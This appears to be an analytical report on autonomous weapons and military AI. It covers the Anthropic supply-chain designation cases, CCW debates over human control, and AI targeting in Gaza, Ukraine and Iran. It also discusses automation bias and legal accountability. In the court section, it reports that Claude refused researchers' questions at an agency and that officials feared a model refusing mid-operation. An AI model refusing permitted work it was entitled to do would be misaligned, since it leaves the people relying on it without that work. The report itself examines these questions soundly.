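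Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled one of them unlawful and permanently blocked it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the relevant law concerns the danger of an "adversary" compromising a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

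On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require the government to show malice. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. It also concluded that the order was a response to the rejected contract term and not to Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

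Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's decision, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026). In the meantime, the department can use the law that the appeals court considered to order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from department contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the other designation.

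Neither court decided whether an army may lawfully use a language model in an autonomous weapon, or whether "any lawful use" is a sufficient limit. IHL prohibits an army from launching a weapon whose effects it cannot limit, so Anthropic's condition on weapons adds little if IHL is applied correctly. But the department decides for itself whether a use is lawful, and it may overestimate the model's reliability. The company that trained the model may know more about its weaknesses than the department does.

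The reported OpenAI clause has a similar weakness because it refers partly to department policy, and the Pentagon is rewriting its directive on autonomous weapons. If the new policy required less human control, the clause would restrict the department less without any change to the contract. IHL does not cover mass domestic surveillance unless it is connected with an armed conflict. Without that connection, only a country's own law and human rights law can limit it.

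The government also reasonably complains that a private company should not be able to stop an operation halfway through because it interprets its terms of use differently from the officers in charge. Limits that a legislature or treaty sets in advance would meet this objection, because they would bind the department without giving a supplier a veto. They would also meet Anthropic's concern if they covered reliability as well as legality.

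### What each side would have to show

States that rely on existing law would have to show that different armies apply it in roughly the same way. They could each answer the legal questions in the United Nations' collection of scenarios for autonomous weapons, then publish and compare their answers. If American, Turkish and French lawyers reached the same conclusion about a munition searching a busy road, a treaty would have less to add. Secret reviews and disputed rules currently make it hard to establish whether armies apply the law alike. The ICRC noted in November that the experts had failed to agree on the content of specific bans or limits, which suggests that the answers would differ.

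The United States and Russia would also need evidence that autonomous weapons protect civilians. They would have to compare civilian harm from similar attacks with and without autonomous functions, because a general claim about precision is not evidence about a particular use. The ICRC replies that today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought widespread devastation. That is a reason for doubt, but it does not separate the effects of autonomy from those of commanders' decisions. Opponents of the ICRC's proposals would also have to identify useful weapons that the proposals would prohibit. The proposals would not prohibit a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open sea, because the missiles are military by nature and the gun does not target people.

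To show that existing law is not enough, the ICRC and campaigners would have to find realistic attacks that it permits, or leaves in serious doubt, and that states ought to prevent. The clearest case would be an autonomous weapon that attacks only soldiers and reliably recognises surrender, but none exists yet. For now, the main argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that armies will use imperfect versions and that the weapons will spread. Supporters could strengthen this argument with tests showing how often current systems miss signs of injury or surrender.

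A treaty would also need a way to detect violations. An army can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its software, and an inspector examining it might see no difference. A treaty could require armies to keep records of who selected each target, but a government that broke the rules might also falsify the records. Existing law has the same problem, because outsiders cannot easily tell what a commander knew at launch. Supporters of a treaty therefore need to show that its limits on targets, area and duration would be easier to check than a commander's judgement.

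## How much human judgement an attack requires

No rule of international humanitarian law (IHL) contains the words "human control". The treaties list what attackers must foresee, verify and prevent, but do not specify how much of that work a machine may do. Governments that want a duty of human control must therefore infer it from existing rules, and other governments reject that inference. The dispute matters even without a new treaty, because armies already use software that proposes targets and drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

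### Where a duty of human control could come from

The ICRC told the CCW expert group in 2026 that the rules on attacks require users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An attacker who cannot anticipate what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at a military objective or weigh the harm to civilians. The ICRC therefore concluded that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack, though not necessarily the weapon itself. On this view, the crew of a ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea is in control even if nobody approves each shot.

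Britain emphasises judgement. Its delegate pointed out that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to judge an attack's expected effects and anticipated advantage. Armies then apply those judgements through control measures, which may be orders to people or technical limits on a weapon, such as a software boundary that a munition cannot cross.

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that other governments objected at the group's March session that human control is not part of IHL at all. Pakistan replied that the question was whether the group's safeguards could meet the challenges of this century, whatever words IHL had used before. The absence of the words "human control" from IHL proves little on its own, since the law does not mention radar or video links either, and an attacker may still have to use them as a feasible precaution. But it does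 let each state draw its own inference about whether the law requires human control.

In *The machines must not choose who dies*, Owuamanam (2026) objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. Someone may authorise the weapon's deployment, he writes, but nobody makes a decision of conscience about the death when it happens. He wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they become. If his argument requires a person to seriously consider another's death, an officer who approves a name on a screen within seconds may not meet that standard either.

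### What three phrases would require of a commander

The US Department of Defense has used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, in the directive that also sets its approval process for autonomous weapons. The United States told the CCW group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because the right level differs between weapons, missions and even functions of the same weapon. In its view, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

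The CCW drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to ensure it. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In 2016 the group said such control involves predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgement with a chance to intervene, and accountability.

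The table applies the three phrases to the loitering munition from the earlier sections, which searches a road for military trucks.

| Phrase | Before launch | During flight | At the moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" (United States) | Understand the weapon and decide where, when and why to use it | The munition must keep to the intended time and area, or else stop or ask for instructions | Nobody has to approve the individual truck |
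| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW draft, December 2025) | Assess whether the expected effects are lawful, and limit the types of target, area, duration and number of strikes | No significant change to the mission without a person, and a timely way to deactivate the munition or a mechanism that disables it | Nobody has to approve the individual truck |
| "Meaningful human control" (campaigners) | Know the munition and the road well enough to foresee what will trigger a strike | A person must have a chance to intervene in time | Strict limits may be enough for a truck, but the munition may not select people as targets |

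All three phrases put most of the burden on the commander before launch. A commander who knows only the classifier's accuracy figure would not satisfy any of them.

The standards differ more once the munition is in the air. If the enemy jams the link five minutes after launch, the American directive allows the munition to carry on within the time and area that the commander intended, and the CCW draft allows it to carry on if it can disable itself. Campaigners would ask whether losing the chance to intervene had made the attack uncontrolled, which would depend on how tightly the commander had limited it. None of the standards sets a maximum area or search time. The ICRC likewise argued that the CCW measures were already so general that states had no reason to weaken them.

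### How the CCW wording changed

| Date | Wording | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | "Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement" | |
| November 2024 | "Context-appropriate human control and judgement" | The draft would have banned systems that operate without it |
| December 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The draft stated a need for it, but had no ban on systems that lack it |
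| July 2026 | Human judgement and control | The draft report listed four groups of measures |
| August and September 2026 | "Control and human judgment" | The word "human" no longer applied directly to "control" |

Campaigners accepted the early changes. Commenting on the July 2024 draft, Article 36 (2024) treated "human involvement and judgement" as equivalent to meaningful human control. Campaigners cared more about the ban in the November 2024 text, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes, than about the wording. After the group removed it, Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for an explicit prohibition to be restored and said the exact term mattered less. The group had also dropped a requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"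 to its users.

The chair also moved the concept from the part of the draft that restated existing law to the part on rules specific to autonomous weapons. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, he did so because the earlier part dealt only with existing obligations. The move helped states that deny IHL already contains the duty, although the ICRC continued to argue that it does.

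Varella reported that in March 2026 the United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations rejected this as too weak to protect civilians. Good faith concerns whether a commander is honest, and an honest commander may still not know what will trigger the weapon. Protecting civilians would therefore depend mostly on "care", which the proposal did not define.

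The chair then suggested "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the new order because "human judgment and control" could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. Britain also supported it, arguing that human control is only one of several kinds of control an army needs. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control. In its 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked the group to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment".

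The change in wording is substantive. The new wording easily covers software boundaries, which are a useful form of control. But a government could also argue that the text requires only a single judgement by a commander at launch, followed by limits that the machine enforces. Bangladesh warned that human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural".

States also disagreed, for the same reason, over how long the judgement must last. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. That is a good objection to a universal rule, but a poor one to a rule for munitions that circle for 40 minutes, because their operators have time to notice a school bus. New Zealand wanted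 compliance to cover action as well as the legal assessment.

They also disagreed about the listed measures. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though the details would vary. Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as a set that must all be met, and thought the circumstances should determine which ones an army needed. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked the chair to restore a limit on the number of strikes, which the December draft had included. Such a limit is valuable because it caps the damage from an unforeseen mistake. With only a limit on area, a swarm could make the same mistake 50 times inside that area.

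On 3 September the chair circulated a revised report and asked states to treat its paragraph on control as a compromise, according to the United Nations transcript. The group adopted the report the next day with the words "control and human judgment". Türkiye said it understood these words to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct control over a weapon, according to the transcript of that session. States that accept the ICRC's reading of IHL and states that accept Türkiye's can therefore endorse the same sentence and give their commanders different instructions.

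### Gaza: software that recommends and officers who approve

Recent wars test these phrases, but Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. An army's admissions, anonymous insiders' statements to a journalist and an opponent's allegations deserve different degrees of trust.

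The best-known case concerns decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. The Israeli military has acknowledged using The Gospel, which it described on its website in November 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly. It said the software makes a recommendation, with the aim that this match a human analyst's own identification. The statement is good evidence that the system exists and of what it is for, but weaker evidence of how well analysts check the recommendations, because the military was describing its own conduct.

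The detailed allegations come from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. In November 2023 they reported that The Gospel recommended buildings and other structures for attack. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'* that another system, Lavender, marked people. He relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously. According to them:

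- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, mainly in the first weeks of the war.
- Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, after which the army approved its widespread use.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was male.
- The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant.

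The military told +972 that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of approved targets. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

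Both sides therefore accept that the army had a data tool of this name, but they dispute what it produced and how officers used it. The officers described what they and their colleagues did, while the military described what its rules require, so part of each account could be accurate. Six insiders who agree are better evidence than one, but all six spoke to the same journalist, and outsiders cannot check the sample behind the 90 per cent figure.

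If the officers' figures are right, an error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people means that about 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take one person about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A check of the person's sex would miss almost all of the errors, because a male civilian with a name or telephone history similar to a militant's would pass it.

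The approval could also be out of date by the time of the strike. Abraham's sources described delays between the alert that a man had entered his house and the bombing. In some cases the army destroyed the house and killed the family when the man was not there, so the officer who approved the strike did not know whom it would kill.

The CCW group's text covers none of this, because officers chose the targets and the timing. An army could comply with every measure on autonomous weapons and still approve thousands of machine recommendations at 20 seconds each. The duty to verify targets still applies, and a 20-second check would be hard to defend if there had been time to look at the person's file.

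The campaign group Article 36 wants separate rules for this kind of software. Its paper *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until such rules exist. Guyot and Moyes acknowledge claims that the technology could protect civilians, but reply that the pattern so far has been more attacks with "scant human evaluation". The evidence from Gaza supports their concern about how armies use such systems. It gives less support for a complete halt, because an army that reviewed each recommendation thoroughly could also use software to find signs that a target is civilian.

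### Ukraine: drones that finish an attack without their pilot

Jamming is the main reason for drone autonomy in Ukraine. A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its camera feed, and often loses the picture just before impact, when the drone is low and close to enemy jammers. Developers on both sides responded with software that tracks a target in the camera image. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone can then fly the last stretch by itself even if the link fails.

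Kateryna Bondar of CSIS documented this practice in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. Her study is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, but the improvement will vary with weather, jamming and target.

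If the pilot chose the specific vehicle, neither the CCW group's description nor the American directive treats such a drone as an autonomous weapon. The pilot makes the legal judgement when marking the vehicle. After that, control over the effects depends on how well the software tracks the target. If smoke hides a tank for a second and the software switches to an ambulance beside it, the pilot can no longer stop the attack. The risk is small over a few seconds and grows with the distance the drone covers alone.

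A drone that looks for its own target after losing the link can attack a target that no person chose. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that Russia was using such a weapon, the V2U, which could search for and select targets with AI. The agency had examined the captured hardware, but Ukraine is a party to the war, and a drone's ability to select targets does not show that it did so in a particular attack. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots, citing a New York Times article, stated that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield in Ukraine. Whether those weapons were autonomous in the CCW sense depends on who chose the targets, which news reports that call a weapon "autonomous" often do not make clear.

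Owuamanam cites an older case, a loitering munition in Libya in 2020, as the first reported use of such a weapon against people. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in 2021 that the munitions were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operator. This case is uncertain in the same way, because the panel did not establish that a munition had picked out and killed a particular person in that mode.

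### Iran: reports of AI in target selection

The United States used AI systems in its 2026 campaign against Iran, according to several independent reports. Bloomberg reported in early March that AI was a key tool for speeding up the military's operations. Varella wrote that the military kept using Anthropic's Claude during its dispute with the company. The Washington Post reported that Claude helped identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but "identify" could mean that the software proposed the targets, sorted a list that analysts had already made, or summarised the intelligence about them.

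The figure also reveals little about human review. Fifty officers working 12 hours each could have spent an average of 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while five officers would have averaged under four minutes. If planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, even a short final check might have followed months of work. To judge the review, outsiders would need to know how many people took part, what evidence they saw and how often they rejected a recommendation.

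Claims that AI caused civilian deaths in Iran are even weaker. Stop Killer Robots writes that reports have linked military AI there to serious harm to civilians, but it does not identify a strike or explain what the software contributed. To confirm such a claim, an investigator would need records showing that a software mistake led to the attack, because outdated map data or a pilot's error can also cause a strike on a school when no AI is used.

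The case concerns decision support unless evidence emerges that software launched strikes by itself. The limit on fully autonomous weapons that Anthropic wanted in its contract does not cover software that proposes targets for officers to approve.

### Whether people accept machine advice too readily

Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output. Experiments provide good evidence for it, though few of the participants were soldiers deciding on real attacks.

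*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) came closest to studying a military decision. More than 500 people, students in one experiment and online participants in another, took part in a simulated drone mission. They briefly saw pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then classified one of the pictures without its mark. A robot then advised them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. The advice was random, but the participants did not know this.

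When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, up to about two-thirds. According to the researchers' university, their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent after the bad advice. The task was deliberately uncertain, so participants had little evidence to support their first answers when the robot objected. A trained analyst with a full file might resist more, but one with 20 seconds to decide may be in a similar position to the participants.

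In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A one-day course for officers could therefore increase their automation bias.

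The bias does not appear everywhere. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands on decisions in public administration, including one with more than 1,300 civil servants. They did not find that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. This is a reason not to blame machines alone when an officer approves a bad recommendation, since approving recommendations may be the unit's usual practice.

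Experiments also show that people can stop looking when a machine helps them. In a study by Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event that the instruments showed correctly, the students using it responded properly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it.

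Real weapons have produced similar failures. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system but not enough about identifying false alarms. The crew could have refused to fire, so a human was in the loop as the term is usually used.

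Over-reliance on software can remove most of the benefit of a human check, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose software recommends 100 people as targets and 10 of them are civilians. A reviewer who judges each case without seeing the software's recommendation is right 70 per cent of the time. The army attacks only when the reviewer agrees with the software.

| How the reviewer works | Correct targets approved | Civilians approved | Civilians as a share of those approved |
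|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Judges independently | 63 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Judges, but drops two-thirds of objections | 81 | 7.7 | 8.6% |

The independent reviewer halves the danger to civilians, despite being less accurate than the software, because both must agree before an attack. This requirement also causes the army to pass up 27 lawful targets. If the reviewer drops two-thirds of their objections, about the rate at which participants gave way in the drone experiment, the army regains most of those targets, but most of the software's mistakes also get through. In the table, the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the software's. If both rely on the same faulty telephone data, even the independent reviewer will catch fewer mistakes.

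### Whether approving a target means controlling the attack

A person who approves a target has the authority to prevent an attack. To control the attack, that person must also be able to recognise a wrong target and foresee roughly what the weapon will do after approval. An officer who approves a strike after checking only that the target is male cannot recognise a wrong target. A pilot whose drone may switch to another vehicle cannot fully foresee what it will do. In Gaza, if the +972 accounts are accurate, some officers could do neither, since they neither examined the evidence nor knew who would be in the house.

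By the ICRC's standard of control over effects, the crew of the ship's gun has more control than an officer who signs a list of names, even though the crew does not approve each shot. Requiring approval for every strike would therefore be a poor substitute for limits on where and when a weapon may attack. It might even make armies less careful about those limits, because everyone would assume that the person approving each strike would catch any errors.

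This favours the ICRC's version of the duty over a rule that a human must press the button. It also exposes a weakness in the American phrase, because "appropriate" judgement could mean a detailed review or a glance, and the directive lets the army that benefits from speed decide which is appropriate. Supporters of the phrase could answer that commanders need that freedom and that IHL already prohibits careless approval. That answer would be stronger if armies recorded how their staff review recommendations.

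An army could test whether its reviewers exercise judgement by putting known false targets among the software's recommendations, without telling the reviewers which ones, and counting how many they reject. If a unit rejected 95 out of 100, that would be good evidence that its reviewers were checking the targets. A unit that approved 90 would be passing on the software's decisions, and its commander could not honestly claim that people were verifying the targets. The army would have to repeat the test under the time pressure of a real campaign, since reviewers who do well with 10 targets a day may approve almost everything when they have 200.

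## Who answers for an unlawful attack

When an attack breaks the law, a state may owe compensation and individuals may go to prison. State and individual responsibility have different requirements, and an autonomous weapon makes individual responsibility much harder to establish than the state's.

Suppose the loitering munition from the earlier sections flags a bus as a troop carrier and destroys it, killing 30 civilians. The enemy had carried soldiers in buses of that type earlier in the war, so the developers had included pictures of such buses in the training data. An operator launched the munition on a commander's order, a company supplied the classifier, and nobody intended to hit a civilian bus.

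### The state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the general rule that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The munition is the army's equipment, so the strike counts as the conduct of the soldiers who launched it, and a claimant does not have to prove that anyone meant to kill civilians. The CCW expert group confirmed that this principle applies to autonomous weapons in the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022).

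A claimant must still prove a breach. The destruction of the bus does not prove one, because the rules on attacks depend on what the attackers could expect and which precautions were feasible. Launching the munition on the ordinary road described earlier, where it had a 72 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, would be indiscriminate, and the state would be responsible. If the commander had reliable reports that civilians had left the area and the bus drove in unexpectedly, perhaps nobody broke a rule.

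Even a strong claim can be decided only by a court with the power to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a country's courts generally cannot try a foreign state for what its armed forces did in war. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Because the case was settled, the court never decided whether the crew had broken the law.

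### The operator

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeal judges interpreted that phrase to mean virtual certainty, so being aware of a serious risk is not enough.

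Prosecutors would therefore have to prove that the operator meant the munition to hit civilians or was virtually certain that it would. The operator in this case expected the munition to find an army truck. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent, so the prosecution would probably fail. It would have a better chance if the operator had seen the bus on a live video link, recognised it as civilian and chosen not to abort. But the Rome Statute has no general rule on failing to act, so the defence could argue that letting a strike continue is different from directing one.

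Whether an attack meets the test of virtual certainty can depend on how many launches are counted. A 72 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle is not virtual certainty, but if the same commander sends five munitions, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one hits a civilian vehicle is 1 − 0.28⁵, or about 99.8 per cent. Careful commanders could meet the test in the same way. Near the front, where 95 per cent of the flagged vehicles were military, 100 launches would also be almost certain to hit at least one civilian vehicle. A court would have to decide whether to consider one launch or the whole campaign, and the defence would still argue that the army aimed every munition at military vehicles.

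### The commander

A commander who orders the launch can be guilty of the same crime as the operator, and the same mental element is required. The commander usually knows more than the operator, because test results and reports on civilian traffic go to headquarters. Prosecutors would need those documents and proof that the commander had read and understood them.

Article 28 adds command responsibility, which covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control. The standard is lower, requiring only that the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

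This lower standard would probably not help in the bus case, because Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate. The operator lacked intent and so committed no crime, and a munition, not being a person, cannot commit one. The standard would matter if operators had knowingly used the munitions against civilian traffic and the commander had ignored the signs. Even then, conviction is difficult. The ICC's first conviction under Article 28, of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, was overturned on appeal in 2018, partly because the trial judges had erred in assessing which measures he could reasonably have taken.

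After one mistaken strike on a bus, the commander can plausibly say that nobody foresaw the error. A commander who has read reports of five such strikes and orders another launch under the same conditions knows much more, and could be directly liable for the next strike. But this depends on somebody investigating the earlier strikes and reporting the results.

### The developer and the supplier

The ICC can try people but not companies. To convict an engineer of assisting a war crime, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and that somebody committed the crime. Neither is likely here. National prosecutors might be able to charge an engineer who hid the fact that the classifier confused buses with troop carriers, for example with fraud or manslaughter.

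Families could sue the company for supplying a defective product, though some countries protect military suppliers from such claims. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of the Vincennes's Aegis combat system, but an American appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In Boyle, a 1988 case, the US Supreme Court also shielded suppliers whose equipment met precise government-approved specifications, provided they had warned the government of any dangers known to them but not to it.

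### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that these difficulties cannot be overcome for sufficiently autonomous weapons, because nobody could fairly be blamed. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) assumes that fighting a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Killing people without accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", he writes, and their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they died. He also points out that prosecuting war crimes requires identifying the people who committed them.

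His example is harsher than the bus. An aircraft directed by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, with full knowledge of the situation and for reasons of its own. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle takes on the risk. If the system learns from experience, they also cannot predict or control its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
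- **The commanding officer** accepts the risk that a weapon will go astray, as with long-range artillery. But Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once the machine really chooses its own targets, since the officer's orders no longer determine what it does.
- **The machine** could be responsible only if punishment were possible, and punishment requires a being that can suffer in a way people find morally compelling. An army that built such a machine would have to mourn its destruction like a soldier's death, and so would have lost the main reason for sending machines to fight.

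Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but cannot bear full responsibility for their decisions. A child sent to assassinate someone might be more reliable than a bomb, but might still choose to kill someone else. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

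*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, replies that this picture of the machine is incoherent, because the machine would make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers are a fair counterexample, since they do the same. The law's treatment of child soldiers also suggests a way around the responsibility gap. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to fight, so courts can punish the adults who sent them without proof that those adults controlled each killing. Legislators could similarly make it a crime to launch a weapon without adequate control over it.

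Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his time were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The same is true of the munition that hit the bus, because its classifier made a kind of error that testers can measure and had no reasons of its own. Sparrow's argument requires more than unpredictability, and he admits that the sense in which a machine "could" choose otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious". The responsibility gap in the bus case arises more simply, because the ICC's rules do not punish carelessness or risk-taking that falls short of virtual certainty.

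### Whether recklessness is enough

Some laws do punish risk-taking. Additional Protocol I requires its members to treat "grave breaches" as crimes, including "wilfully" making civilians the object of attack. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying a general who had besieged Sarajevo, held that "wilfully" covers recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) but not negligence (failing to notice a risk one should have noticed).

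The table shows how much depends on what the commander knew before launching the munition that hit the bus.

| What the commander knew | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? | State in breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition would hit a civilian bus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Most vehicles it flagged would probably be civilian | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Nothing about the traffic, because nobody had checked | No | Doubtful | Yes |
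| Reliable reports said civilians had left | No | No | Probably not |

Recklessness fills much of the gap in the second row, but only where national or international law allows it. The third row is more troubling because a recklessness standard can reward ignorance. A commander who studied the error rates and launched anyway would be in greater legal danger than one who never asked for them. Courts in some countries treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, but it is hard to tell whether an officer chose not to know or was too busy to ask.

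### A duty of care for those who approve the weapon

A duty of care would deal with the third row. The law could require named people to test the classifier in the conditions of its intended use, pass the reviewers' limits on to its users, and check the civilian traffic before a launch. Anyone who failed to do so would be punished for that failure, not for the munition's choice of target. This would answer Sparrow's complaint that officers would take the blame for decisions they did not control. Commanders can already be punished under Article 28 if they should have known what their soldiers were doing, so legislators could extend that standard to their weapons.

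The duty would be difficult to enforce when the mistakes are spread across many people. Testers might have photographed only a few buses. The reviewer might have approved the weapon only for open country, the trainer might have left that condition out of the course, and the commander might never have heard of it. Each of them would have done something wrong, but a court might find no single failure serious enough to hold that person responsible for 30 deaths. Staff who fear prosecution might also focus on completing forms instead of looking for problems. The duty could still reduce the number of such attacks, even if it rarely led to a long prison sentence, because a named person would be responsible for each task.

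### Ordinary weapons and accidents

Ordinary weapons also kill civilians without anyone being guilty of a crime. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. Nobody bans gunships because of such cases, so critics of Sparrow can ask why autonomous weapons should be treated differently.

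Sparrow anticipated the point. He replies that accidents are regrettable exceptions, but a weapon is unethical if it is "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible for the deaths it causes. He objects to anti-personnel mines for the same reason, since nobody decides which civilian will step on one.

How an army uses its weapons determines whether guilt would typically be impossible to establish. If a named officer chooses a small area and knows the weapon's error rate and the traffic there, responsibility is at least as clear as it is with artillery. If thousands of munitions search whole districts for targets for weeks, an army could describe every civilian death as a separate malfunction, even though the total was predictable from its own statistics. The comparison with ordinary weapons is therefore a good reply only for tightly limited attacks.

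Sparrow also warns that keeping a person in the loop may not solve the problem. A fighter pilot who relies on a computer to identify aircraft might destroy the wrong one because the display misidentified it. The same question of responsibility arises when an officer approves a target recommended by software such as Lavender, but the officer must answer for approving it. If the army allowed only 20 seconds for that decision, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the limit.

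### What the CCW elements say about accountability

Besides the rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) said that states must ensure individual accountability. States should also give users understandable controls, clear instructions and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. These measures would also help prosecutors, since an officer trained on the classifier's weaknesses cannot easily claim ignorance of them. The draft also required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken IHL.

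In September 2026 Russia asked the group to delete the paragraph on investigations, saying it interfered in states' internal affairs, according to a United Nations transcript. Pakistan replied that the paragraph let each state choose its own procedure, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. The chair kept a shorter version, which he told the group contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The report the group adopted on 4 September includes measures on responsibility and accountability but creates no court, outside investigator or new offence.

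The United States objected to a phrase that described civilians as the object of an attack "by" autonomous weapons. Its delegate said that weapons are not persons and proposed "by means of" instead. The correction is useful because it makes clear that the attacker is always a person. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is largely right about individuals, but states answer for their forces however little control anyone had. A commander can be blamed for giving up control, but only if the law makes doing so an offence.

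### Missing records, secrecy and few investigations

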